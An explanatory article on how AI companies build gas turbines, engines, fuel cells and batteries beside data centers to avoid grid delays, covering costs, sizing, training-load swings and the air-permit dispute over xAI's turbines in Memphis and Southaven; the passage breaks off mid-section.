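# On-Site Power Generation for AI Data Centers

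## Why a data center would build its own power plant

On-site power generation means making electricity where it is used. Hospitals and factories have long kept generators, mostly for emergencies. Since 2024, companies that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models have done this on a far larger scale. They install gas turbines, gas-burning piston engines, batteries and fuel cells (which make electricity from gas by an electrochemical reaction, without burning it) beside their data centers, the large buildings that house their computers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, led the way with rented turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google now have projects of their own, mostly in the United States. The companies are doing this mainly because the public grid cannot connect their data centers as soon as they want to start.

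### The meter and four ways to relate to the grid

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, usually measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One GW is 1,000 MW. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured here in megawatt-hours (MWh). A data center that draws a constant 1,000 MW uses 1,000 MWh every hour and 8.76 million MWh a year. Developers often quote IT capacity, the power available to the computers alone. Cooling and other overheads use additional power, so a campus with 1 GW of IT capacity needs more than 1 GW in total.

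A site's electricity meter sits where the site connects to the grid and measures the electricity that passes between them. Anything on the customer's side, including generators, is "behind the meter". In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) sort sites into four configurations: grid-supplied, grid-parallel, export-only and off-grid. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry. The table applies these configurations to a data center that needs 1,000 MW. Grid-parallel has three rows because the size of the plant and the size of the grid connection can vary separately.

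| Configuration | Generators on site | Most it may import | What follows at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | Backup only | 1,000 MW | The grid carries everything; the generators start only in an outage |
| Grid-parallel, small plant | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | The plant supplies 250 MW and the grid the other 750 MW |
| Grid-parallel, large plant, full connection | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | The plant carries the load, and the grid could replace all of it |
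| Grid-parallel, large plant, small connection | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | At least 750 MW must come from the site; if the plant fails, that much computing stops unless other supply steps in |
| Export-only | At least 1,000 MW | Nothing | The site can sell a surplus but cannot buy |
| Off-grid | At least 1,000 MW | No connection | The site lives on what it makes |

An export-only site buys no electricity, but unlike an off-grid site, it is connected to the grid. Its generators turn in sync with all the others on the network, which helps keep the frequency steady when demand jumps. An off-grid site has to keep its frequency steady using only its own equipment.

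Sites also move between configurations. Many open on their own generators and join the grid later, an arrangement called bridge power.

### Why the grid takes years

A developer can build a data center in 12 to 24 months, while the grid connection takes three to seven years, according to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026). An analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at four years in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries*. The often-quoted national figure of five years is for connecting new power plants, so it may not apply to data centers. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses such power-plant data as a stand-in for data centers.

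Part of the wait is for engineering studies. Supply and demand on a grid must match every second, so the utility studies how each large new connection would affect the network before approving it. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) notes that in some places the network changes so quickly that a study is out of date before the engineers finish it. Developers lengthen the wait by filing requests with several utilities at once to see which answers first. In mid-2024 AEP Ohio, a utility serving much of central Ohio, had requests for 35 GW, 68% of it for sites on land the developers did not control.

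Utilities can remove speculative requests from such a queue by asking for money. Ohio's new terms for large customers cut the requests from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). But AEP Ohio said in late 2025 that it could not reliably serve any of the remaining 13 GW until the last quarter of 2031, Rabobank reports.

Equipment is also in short supply. The transformers that link a new power plant to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months historically, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) in *US Grid Constraints*. They describe a familiar pattern in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027, then delays it to 2029, often without penalty.

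Behind all this lies a shortage of power plants. In June 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated how much new demand the American grid could still take on, region by region, with a simple subtraction:

spare capacity = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserves

Accredited supply is the capacity operators can count on when supply is tightest. It discounts gas plants for breakdowns, and solar farms and batteries much more. On this measure, the country's spare capacity was already close to zero and would turn negative by 2027. The grid was gaining only about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year for all new customers, while the same analysts expected 21 GW of new data centers in 2026 alone. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, secured a reserve margin of 14.4% in its auction for 2027–28 against a target of 20%, a shortfall of about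 6,500 MW.

A negative number means that reserves are smaller than the rules require, not that a blackout is imminent. The estimate is also open to dispute. Shayle Kann, an energy investor who interviewed Eliahou Ontiveros for Latitude Media in 2026, guessed that the grid would add about 35 GW of accredited capacity a year and thought that wires and substations were a tighter limit than generation. The disagreement matters little to a developer, because a shortage of either substations or power plants would delay a campus.

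### What an earlier start is worth

Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a power plant for an off-grid campus with 1 GW of IT capacity at about $5 billion. In December 2025 Pandey and colleagues estimated that an AI cloud company, which rents out computers, earns $10–12 million a year per MW, or $10–12 billion per GW. The plant's cost therefore equals five to six months of revenue. By September 2026 SemiAnalysis based its argument on a much higher revenue estimate. Holbrook and colleagues write that 1 GW of capacity used to answer paid requests to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year at gross margins above 90%, so the plant pays for itself in 20 days.

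The tenfold gap arises mainly because the smaller figure is for a cloud company, which rents out chips by the hour, while the $100 billion is for a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which sells what its model produces on those chips. The $100 billion therefore includes the value of the model as well as what the developer pays the cloud company. It is best treated as an upper limit because it assumes the chips serve paying customers all year, whereas developers use many of theirs to train the next model.

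Signed contracts are firmer evidence for the rental figure. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) derives $9.7 million per MW a year from a deal between Microsoft and the cloud company IREN, and cites $20–25 million for four deals by Nebius, a competitor. Newkirk and colleagues value an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip at its market rent of $2.40, or roughly $16 million a year per MW of the site's design load.

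Eliahou Ontiveros told Latitude Media that a gigawatt of data center costs about $50 billion to build and equip. At IREN's rate, it would collect $48.5 billion in rent over five years, so nearly all of the rent would go toward paying for the chips and buildings. But once the company has bought the chips, that money is spent whether they run or not, so each idle month would lose the company almost a full month's rent.

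Some of the revenue postponed by a delay can still be earned later. Chips that start late can also retire late, though at lower rents because newer chips will outperform them. An owner with several sites can also install the chips wherever there is power. Newkirk and colleagues count every idle hour as lost at full price, which overstates the advantage of whichever power source is quickest to build.

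Under harsher assumptions, only half the rental revenue is margin and the company eventually recovers half of what a delay postpones. The plant then has to save 20 to 24 months to earn back its $5 billion. Rabobank estimates that gas engines and smaller turbines take 12 to 24 months to get into operation, which saves two to three years compared with a four-year wait. So the plant still earns back its cost at ordinary rental rates, without counting the $100 billion, but barely if it takes the full 24 months. The case fails if the chips arrive late, if nobody has rented the building, or if the plant has to wait for a permit or a pipeline.

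### The price of the electricity

On-site power usually costs more than grid power. Rabobank estimated in May 2026 that on-site gas costs $100–165 per MWh, against $90–95 for grid supply. Modo Energy estimates $125 for gas engines and $66 for the grid. The comparison depends heavily on which costs the analyst includes. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) finds that a combined-cycle plant, which uses its exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, can generate for $47 per MWh, well below a grid price of $92, but that the complete site pays about $114, including standby charges.

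Reliability explains much of the difference. A grid spreads the risk of breakdown over thousands of generators, while a single plant needs spare machines or some other backup. Under common maintenance estimates used by S&P Global (2026), a single combined-cycle plant is out of service 9% of the time, or 788 hours a year.

For a data center that draws 1,000 MW all year, Modo Energy's price gap of $59 per MWh comes to about $520 million. That is a great deal of money and still only about 5% of $10 billion in rent; Modo Energy itself puts the premium at 2–6% of revenue. (These prices already include the cost of building the plant, so the premium does not come on top of the $5 billion.)

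### The case for staying on the grid

The generators that arrive soonest tend to waste the most fuel. Simple-cycle turbines, which release their hot exhaust unused, make up about 46% of the planned off-grid equipment examined in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather, 2026), and piston engines make up about 34%. *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026), from the energy research group RMI, argues that a grid connection is cleaner, cheaper and fast enough, although it accepts that developers avoid the grid because on-site power is faster.

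Solar power can be cheaper than gas even when a developer places a high value on speed. Newkirk and colleagues compared the cost of power sources across the continental United States, including the value of chips left idle while waiting for power. Off-grid solar panels with batteries, wired to avoid conversion losses, were cheapest in 85% of locations. When they shortened the time needed for a gas plant from four years to three, solar was still cheapest in about 55% of locations and gas in 35%. However, their gas plants use only turbines. The comparison omits piston engines and fuel cells, which developers choose because they are available sooner.

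*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that planners normally assume a data center will need full power at all times, including the few hours a year when the grid is under strain. If the owner agrees to draw less from the grid in those hours, an arrangement called flexible interconnection, the utility can postpone some upgrades and connect the site sooner. The owner can slow down computing jobs or run them on batteries and generators. *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections* (2026) models the combination. A modest plant behind the meter may therefore help a site connect to the grid sooner.

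Texas has adopted a version of this in its rules. Since July 2026, a 1,000 MW data center with its own new generators can connect if it never draws more than, for example, 100 MW from the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that this lets more of the site start up within the limits of existing lines, but that the state's grid operator does not call it a faster connection. They think flexible demand could free tens of gigawatts nationally but doubt that commercial terms and regulation will allow it soon. BloombergNEF judged in November 2026 that most policies for speeding up connections were still too new to evaluate.

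Google has tried harder than most companies to get its power from the grid. It has signed large flexible-demand deals with utilities, and in February 2026 it announced a Texas data center beside wind and solar farms owned by the power company AES. Cleanview's *Google Is Proving You Don't Need On-Site Gas* found filings for an 850 MW data center with 600 MW of solar and 945 MW of wind. By sharing a grid connection that AES had already spent years securing, Google could expect power in about 18 months instead of five years or more. The project had not yet proved the title's claim, since the wind farm was not due until August 2027, and this approach works only where somebody already holds a suitable connection.

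Google was meanwhile moving toward gas. In January 2026 its partner Crusoe, a data center developer, applied for a permit to build a 933 MW gas plant at their Goodnight campus in Texas, according to Cleanview's *Google Is Considering Natural Gas Without Carbon Capture*. When the news came out that spring, Google had not agreed to buy the plant's output, and Latitude Media's *Hyperscalers say gas is a bridge* described the talks as ongoing. By September Holbrook and colleagues listed 930 MW of off-grid turbines at Goodnight as a Google deployment, along with 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming. Google may have the best alternatives to gas of any company, so if it still wants gas plants, those alternatives probably cannot yet power everything it wants to build.

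### When the grid connection arrives

A bridge plant can still be useful after the data center connects to the grid. The owner can keep it as backup instead of buying diesel generators at roughly $1 million per MW, as xAI's first Memphis site has done. Turbines and engines that start within minutes work well for this. Fuel cells are poorly suited to backup because they run very hot and need about two days to reach full output from cold, as Eliahou Ontiveros told Latitude Media. Their owner would more likely move them to another site that is short of power.

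The plant can also sell electricity to the grid if the grid operator has approved exports as well as imports. In some recent projects, the utility takes over the generators once the data center's grid connection is ready and uses them to serve all its customers.

An owner may keep running on-site plants even after connecting to the grid. Rabobank's *The marathon* estimates that on-site power gets cheaper the longer a plant operates, with engines and small turbines reaching a low of $74–84 per MWh and combined-cycle plants falling to about $55 by the fifteenth year. Both are below the bank's figure of $90–95 for grid power. BloombergNEF warns that such economics could keep gas plants that were meant to be temporary running long after the grid connection arrives.

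## Choosing, sizing and running the equipment

A developer in a hurry often buys whichever generators can arrive first. Pandey and colleagues found that suppliers with room for new orders tended to win contracts almost regardless of other specifications. The choice affects how many spares the owner must buy and how well the plant handles AI training for as long as it runs.

### The main types of generator

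A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through blades that turn a generator. Small turbines are either aircraft-derived or industrial. Aircraft-derived turbines are jet engines fixed to the ground, with a longer shaft and a generator on the end. Industrial turbines are designed for stationary use and run cooler, which makes them cheaper to maintain but less efficient and slower to start. Both kinds can travel by truck and be installed within weeks.

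The largest turbines produce about 400 MW each and usually go into combined-cycle plants, which reuse their exhaust heat and use the least fuel per MWh of any gas plant. But a turbine core weighs 300–500 tons, and building and testing the plant takes 24–30 months. Some developers therefore start with smaller machines and keep them as backup once the large plant is running.

Reciprocating engines work like car engines, though an 11 MW model can be 14 meters long. They waste less fuel than turbines at partial load and cope better with heat and dust, but they need a lot of maintenance. If each engine needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, a fleet of 500 needs more than 2,000 services a year, or about 40 a week.

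In a fuel cell, oxygen ions pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from natural gas, which releases electricity, water and carbon dioxide. Because a fuel cell has no flame, it produces little of the other pollution that complicates air permits. Bloom Energy, which has nearly all the orders, can install its units in weeks. The units cost about twice as much as turbines, and their cells wear out after five or six years. At the end of 2025, the largest fuel-cell plants in operation produced only tens of megawatts.

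Most of the estimates in the table are from Pandey and colleagues, published in December 2025. The newer size ranges for engines and large turbines are from Holbrook and colleagues. Eliahou Ontiveros gave the start-up time for fuel cells to Latitude Media. A dash marks a missing estimate.

| Equipment | One unit | Cost per kW | Lead time | Installation | Cold start to full output | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
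| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | 5–10 minutes | 33–40% |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks | About 20 minutes | 33–40% |
| Large combined-cycle plant | About 400 MW per gas turbine | — | Delivery in 2028–29 | 24–30 months | 30 minutes or more | Above 60% |
| High-speed engine | 0.5–4.5 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Weeks | About 10 minutes | 45–50% |
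| Medium-speed engine | 5–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months | About 10 minutes | 45–50% |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | — | Weeks | About two days | 49–57% |

The efficiencies of turbines and engines are less certain than the other figures. Pandey and colleagues report that combined-cycle plants are 50–80% more efficient than simple-cycle turbines, which implies an efficiency of 33–40% for simple-cycle turbines. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) lists 45–50% for turbines and 35–40% for engines. It appears to have swapped the two ranges, so the table gives engines the higher one.

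### The queue for turbines in late 2026

Turbine lead times have lengthened since then. In July 2026, GE Vernova, one of the three dominant makers of large turbines, had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). Even at the 24 GW a year the company has promised to reach, the backlog amounts to nearly five years of production. Siemens Energy's backlog was close to 70 GW in August, with lead times of three years or more, according to *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026). *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026) reports that by November, Siemens Energy thought high demand could last through 2035.

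Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September that the first open turbine slots were past 2030. Siemens Energy's figure points to late 2029, and in July Ghosh and colleagues gave a much shorter wait of 18–24 months for small turbines. Size probably explains most of the difference, since the shortage is worst for the largest machines. Buyers in a hurry can also take over another buyer's place in the queue. In one such deal, the price was 16% above the original contract, or 46% with all costs included.

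Turbine manufacturers have reasons to expand cautiously. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, at the height of an earlier boom, but GE and Siemens each fell below 10 GW a year at their low points between 2017 and 2022. Four Western companies make most of the turbine blades, and they also supply jet-engine makers. The shortage has still drawn in other sellers. Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). The aircraft developer Boom Supersonic sold 1.2 GW of turbines to Crusoe while still testing the design.

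Data center orders have shifted sharply toward engines, which utilities seldom buy. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, expects to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Fuel cells have also gained. Holbrook and colleagues count 3.8 GW of bookings for Bloom, a fuel cell maker.

### Sizing a plant for 200 MW

With N+1, a plant can still carry its full load after any one generator fails. N+1+1 adds another generator, so the plant can also carry its full load if one fails while another is out for maintenance. Pandey and colleagues give two fleets that would provide N+1+1 for a data center drawing 200 MW, including cooling.

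| | 26 engines of 11 MW | 9 turbines of 30 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity | 286 MW | 270 MW |
| Normal running | 23 engines at 8.7 MW each (79% of rating) | 7 turbines at 28.6 MW each (95%) |
| Just after one fails | 22 engines at 9.1 MW each (83%) | 6 turbines at 30 MW each, 20 MW short |
| After a spare starts | 23 engines at 8.7 MW each | 7 turbines at 28.6 MW each |
| Spares left | 2 | 1 |

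When an engine fails, the other 22 each add about 0.4 MW and the plant can keep running without starting a spare. When a turbine fails, the remaining six can produce only 180 MW. The eighth turbine needs 5–10 minutes to start, and until then batteries must supply the missing 20 MW or the data center must use less power. Supplying 20 MW for ten minutes takes 3.3 MWh, which a small battery by current standards can store. The owner could instead keep eight turbines running at 25 MW each, but this would burn more fuel per MWh.

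Small units also need less spare capacity. Nineteen engines at full output could supply 200 MW, so N+1+1 requires at least 21 engines, or 231 MW. The turbine plant needs all nine turbines, or 270 MW. The five extra engines in the example let the fleet run below full load, which reduces wear, and make it easier to take engines out of service for maintenance. In a hot climate, where turbines lose output, the turbine plant may need ten or eleven machines. A site that relies on one 400 MW turbine would need a second, or several smaller generators, to keep running if the first failed.

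### Socrates South and Shackelford County

Real fleets often mix several models. Williams, an energy company, is building the off-grid Socrates South plant for Meta in New Albany, Ohio. Pandey and colleagues count twelve turbines from Solar Turbines (nine of 16.5 MW and three of 23 MW), three 14.3 MW turbines from Siemens and fifteen 3.1 MW Caterpillar engines. The plant has a nameplate capacity of 306 MW to deliver 200 MW. Some of the turbines run steadily while others await maintenance. The engines, 46 MW in all, start quickly and can replace the two largest turbines if both fail. Mechanics will have to stock parts for four models, and Pandey and colleagues conclude that Williams put speed ahead of easy maintenance.

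Global Energy Monitor's *Socrates South Power Generation Project*, which is based partly on permit filings, lists only two of the 23 MW turbines and a lower rating for the engines, for a total of about 285 MW. By either count, the plant has at least 40% more capacity than it is meant to deliver.

That margin is expensive. Socrates South and a second 200 MW plant will cost about $1.6 billion, according to POWER Magazine's *New 200-MW Gas-Fired Plant in Ohio Will Power Meta Data Center*. That is $4,000 per kW delivered and, if the two plants have similar fleets, about $2,600 per kW installed, well above the $1,500–2,000 in the equipment table. Part of the difference may be work that an equipment estimate leaves out, such as a substation, but a developer who relies on the table alone could budget far too little.

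In Shackelford County, Texas, the energy supplier VoltaGrid is installing 2.3 GW of Jenbacher engines for a campus with 1.4 GW of IT capacity, which OpenAI will use. Most of the extra 64% is for cooling. Pandey and colleagues estimate that the site needs 1.4–1.5 times its IT capacity on the hottest days, or 1.96–2.1 GW. Spare engines add another 10–17%, which brings the total to about 2.3 GW. The plant will have more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, so losing one reduces its capacity by only about 0.2%.

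### Accepting more downtime

The American grid supplies power about 99.93% of the time, which leaves roughly six hours of outages a year. According to Holbrook and colleagues, some off-grid projects plan for only 99% availability (88 hours without power a year) or 99.9% (9 hours) until they can add a grid connection.

Training tolerates power outages better than most computing does. Large clusters break down often, so developers regularly save a model's state and resume from the last checkpoint. xAI and Crusoe therefore left out some spare generators and the usual diesel backup at their first sites in Memphis and in Abilene, Texas.

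The savings can be worth it. Diesel backup for a 1,000 MW site costs about $1 billion. If leaving it out lowers availability from 99.9% to 99%, the site loses another 79 hours a year. At $10–12 billion in annual rent, those hours are worth $90–108 million, so the diesel generators would take about ten years to earn back their cost. A site that earns $100 billion a year by answering paid requests would lose $900 million and should probably buy the backup. (Both sums leave out the time needed to restart the computers and repeat lost work.)

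Microsoft has made a similar choice at its grid-powered Fairwater site in Atlanta, where it aims for 99.99% availability at the cost of 99.9%. It has left out on-site generation and the batteries that normally protect the chips, an approach that depends on an unusually reliable grid supply. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, on solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over the site's first seven months, or about 40 hours of downtime.

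### Why training disturbs a power plant

During training, thousands of chips each work on part of a calculation, then stop to exchange results. Their power use drops while they wait and jumps when they resume. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that these swings occur between once a second and once every few tens of seconds. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 W when working and 100 W when idle. Including losses in its power supply, the difference is 667 W. If 100,000 chips paused together, demand would fall by 67 MW.

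Actual swings can be smaller because the chips do not all go fully idle at once. Holbrook and colleagues report swings of 10–20 MW several times a second at Colossus 1. Even these swings are far too fast for a generator's fuel controls to follow. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) reports that fossil-fuel generators change their output by 5–50 MW a minute. At that rate, the fastest would need 24 seconds to follow a 20 MW change.

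In the meantime, the difference between the power supplied and the power demanded changes the machine's speed. When demand drops, the turbine is still driving the generator as hard as before, so it speeds up and raises the frequency of the electricity above the American standard of 60 Hz. When demand jumps, the turbine slows down and the frequency falls. At an off-grid site, a few generators have to absorb the whole disturbance.

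Ghosh and colleagues simulated an off-grid site whose demand swung between 200 and 300 MW. Eight turbines nominally had enough capacity, but the frequency reached 61.5 Hz. Adding two more turbines reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The test is severe because the researchers scaled up load measurements from a single Nvidia machine, as if power use rose and fell at the same time in every chip on the site.

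The swings can also damage the turbines. Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* that the shaft between a turbine and its generator twists slightly, like a stiff spring. If demand pulses at one of the shaft's natural frequencies, each pulse adds to the twist before the last has died away. Above a certain stress, every cycle uses up part of the shaft's life, and the shaft can eventually crack. Tesla, which sells batteries to prevent such swings, funded the study and employs two of the researchers.

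The Mohave power plant in Southern California lost one shaft in 1970 and another in 1971 because of a resonance with its transmission line. All the historical cases that Hossain and colleagues cite started with grid equipment or controls, so they show that shafts can break this way but not how often AI training would cause it. The main pulse of training is also slower than the 5–55 Hz range that utilities watch for shaft trouble. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes a faster ripple of 5–30 Hz that appears while the chips are working, and this is the more likely danger to shafts.

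Grid operators have begun to limit swings in demand. ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, has proposed that large customers should not repeatedly change their demand by more than 10 MW within five seconds. The swings at Colossus 1 would exceed that limit. Hossain and colleagues complain that utilities have not properly justified such limits.

Deep drops in demand also cause an emissions problem. The burners that keep a modern turbine's pollution low work properly only above about half of full output, or 35% with upgrades. Below that level, emissions of nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and unburned fuel rise sharply.

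### Smoothing the swings

The cheapest remedy to install is software that gives idle chips pointless work. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that such a program eliminated the training pulses on a very large cluster. The extra work wastes electricity, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate would cost tens of millions of dollars a year at a gigawatt site.

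Otherwise the plant needs something that can absorb and release power quickly. Flywheels store energy in a heavy spinning mass and can supply power for 5–30 seconds. Synchronous condensers are generators that spin without an engine. They steady the voltage and add rotating mass, but hold only a few seconds of energy. VoltaGrid uses them alongside its engines. Supercapacitors respond within milliseconds but store very little energy.

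Fuel cells rely on supercapacitors because fuel cell output changes slowly. Bloom says its systems need no extra equipment to manage swings, but suppliers told Holbrook and colleagues that Bloom installs about 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells. At that ratio, the 2.45 GW planned for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, compared with 58 MW for the largest precedent.

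Batteries respond in about a tenth of a second and can run for hours, so they can both smooth swings and cover a failed generator. Grid-following batteries copy the frequency that the turbines set, while grid-forming batteries set it themselves. In simulations by Ghosh and colleagues, 50 MVA (close to 50 MW here) of grid-following batteries and solar panels did not remove the large frequency swings. With 200 MVA of grid-forming batteries and only four turbines, the site ran steadily. The second system was also four times as large, so the type of control alone may not explain the improvement.

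Batteries can also help when a site loses its grid connection. In July 2024, a fault on a Virginia transmission line caused six voltage dips, and data centers drawing about 1,500 MW switched to their own power. Ghosh and colleagues simulated a 300 MW site making the same switch. Batteries took over the load almost at once, and two turbines began supplying power a second later. That turbine timing is optimistic because a cold turbine takes minutes to start.

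The swings at Colossus 1 led xAI to install a first phase of Tesla Megapack batteries that can deliver 150 MW. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) reported in November that xAI was already installing batteries at Colossus 2 that store 5.9 GWh, with more to come. If these can run at full output for two to four hours, which is typical, they can deliver 1.5–3 GW, or 10–20 times as much as those at Colossus 1. Smoothing needs very little of the stored energy, since 20 MW for half a second is less than 3 kWh. The rest could supply a 1 GW load for almost six hours, so xAI is probably counting on the batteries for backup too.

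Other developers are adding batteries on a smaller scale. In June 2026, Ohio approved another off-grid plant for Meta in New Albany, with 250 MW of gas generation and 116 MW of batteries to handle swings and outages, according to Knox Pages' *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2026). Data center customers of Liberty Energy, a supplier of on-site power, install a similar proportion, averaging half as much battery power as gas capacity.

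### Stopping a short circuit

A site with no turbines or engines may have trouble shutting off a short circuit. Breakers usually detect a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Turbines and engines push five to ten times their normal current into a fault. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells connect through inverters, whose electronics would burn out at such currents. Inverters therefore limit their current to about 1.2–2 times normal, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The test network in *An AI-Based Supervisory Measurement Integrity Validation Layer for Cyber-Resilient AC/DC Protection* (2026) uses a limit of 1.5 times normal.

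Suppose a breaker trips at three times normal current. During a fault, a turbine's surge easily exceeds that threshold, but an inverter capped at 1.5 times normal current never reaches it, so current keeps flowing into the fault. If engineers lower the threshold to 1.3 times normal, an ordinary jump in demand could cut off a healthy circuit.

More sophisticated relays, the devices that tell breakers when to open, do not fully solve this. Some detect a fault from sudden changes in voltage and current, but *A Protection-Interoperable Fault Ride-Through Control for Grid-Forming Inverters* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2025) found that these relays become less reliable once an inverter reaches its current limit, because its behavior changes so much. The paper proposes changing how the inverter responds during a fault, and laboratory tests supported the method. The more established remedy is to add synchronous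 condensers, rotating machines that can supply the missing surge, so an off-grid site that burns no gas may still need heavy spinning equipment.

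## Air permits and the dispute over xAI's turbines

Gas plants in the United States normally need an air permit before construction, and plants that could pollute more face a stricter review. xAI ran dozens of turbines at two sites before it had a permit, and local regulators accepted this. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, is now asking a federal court to rule that xAI broke the law at the second site.

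### When a plant counts as a major source

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, sorts plants by their potential to emit. This is how many tons of a pollutant a plant could release in a year at full output, within any enforceable limits. For most gas plants, the pollutant that matters is nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog.

A plant is a major source if it has the potential to emit at least 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant, or 100 tons if it is one of 28 listed types. The list includes large steam power plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts combined-cycle plants among them because they use their exhaust heat to make steam. The 250-ton threshold applies to simple-cycle turbines and engines, but any plant that reaches 100 tons also needs a separate federal operating permit.

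In areas that fail the federal ozone standard, the NOx threshold is lower. It starts at 100 tons a year and falls to 50, 25 or 10 tons in areas with worse ozone problems. For toxic pollutants, the threshold everywhere is 10 tons a year of any one pollutant, such as formaldehyde, or 25 tons a year of all of them combined.

Suppose a simple-cycle plant of 250 MW runs all year and emits 0.10 g of NOx per kWh:

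250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g = 219 million g, or about 241 short tons

The law measures emissions in short tons of 2,000 pounds. The plant is just below the threshold for major-source review, and another 10 MW would put it above. Spare generators can therefore change a plant's legal status. The nine-turbine plant described earlier delivers 200 MW from a nameplate capacity of 270 MW. At the same emission rate, its potential to emit is 261 tons if all nine turbines may run all year, but 193 tons if the owner accepts an enforceable cap of 200 MW.

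According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), the owner of a major source must get a permit before construction begins, and the public must have a chance to comment on the application. Regulators then set emission limits that reflect the "best available control technology", meaning the largest emissions reduction they judge achievable after weighing cost and energy use. The owner must also use computer modeling to show that the plant will not cause pollution in the surrounding air to exceed federal standards.

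Smaller plants usually need a state construction permit as well. Mississippi exempts 15 categories of equipment, including recreational heaters and mobile sources, but none exempts equipment just because it is temporary.

### Catalysts and the EPA's turbine rule

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) is the most effective common way to cut a turbine's NOx. The operator sprays ammonia into the exhaust, which flows over a catalyst where the ammonia and NOx react to form nitrogen and water. This typically removes around 90% of the NOx. SCR takes time to install and needs a large exhaust duct and stack. A simpler method is to inject water into the flame, which cools it so that less NOx forms.

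Whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit depends on a distinction between stationary and mobile equipment. Federal rules treat many portable engines, such as generators on building sites, as "nonroad engines" if they leave a site within 12 months. Regulators limit these engines' emissions mainly through rules for manufacturers, as they do for cars, so owners do not need a permit at each new site. But this category excludes engines covered by federal emission standards for stationary equipment. Those standards already covered gas turbines larger than about 1 MW, and they define a turbine as stationary even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability".

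On January 15, 2026, the EPA published new emission standards for turbines. An anonymous online archive, *Wiki/Primary documents*, describes the rule as a written rejection of the theory that large turbines are nonroad engines. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* says more broadly that the agency confirmed that large gas turbines need permits. Earthjustice is one of two nonprofit law firms representing the NAACP, so this is one side's summary. The rule sets a looser NOx limit for turbines that stay at a site for no more than 24 months, which they can meet without SCR, but the looser limit does not remove the need for a permit.

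### Colossus 1 in Memphis

xAI began running rented turbines at Colossus 1 in the summer of 2024. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, the other firm now representing the NAACP, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines with a capacity of about 420 MW. Thermal images indicated that 33 of them were running. None had an air permit, and local officials had treated them as exempt because they would stay for less than a year.

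In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department granted a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 MW. Opponents appealed. The county's Air Pollution Control Board upheld the permit 6–1 on December 15, 2025, ruling the appeal moot, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*. Because a moot appeal leaves nothing to decide, the vote did not settle whether xAI had needed a permit for the earlier turbines.

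### From 18 turbines to 69 in Southaven

Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but xAI put its power plant about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, where the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality is the regulator. xAI told the department about its plans on July 25, 2025. The department replied four days later with a two-paragraph letter, which the NAACP quotes in its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The department considered the turbines exempt from permits because they were "mobile" (each would stay on a trailer) and "temporary" (each would remain for less than 12 months).

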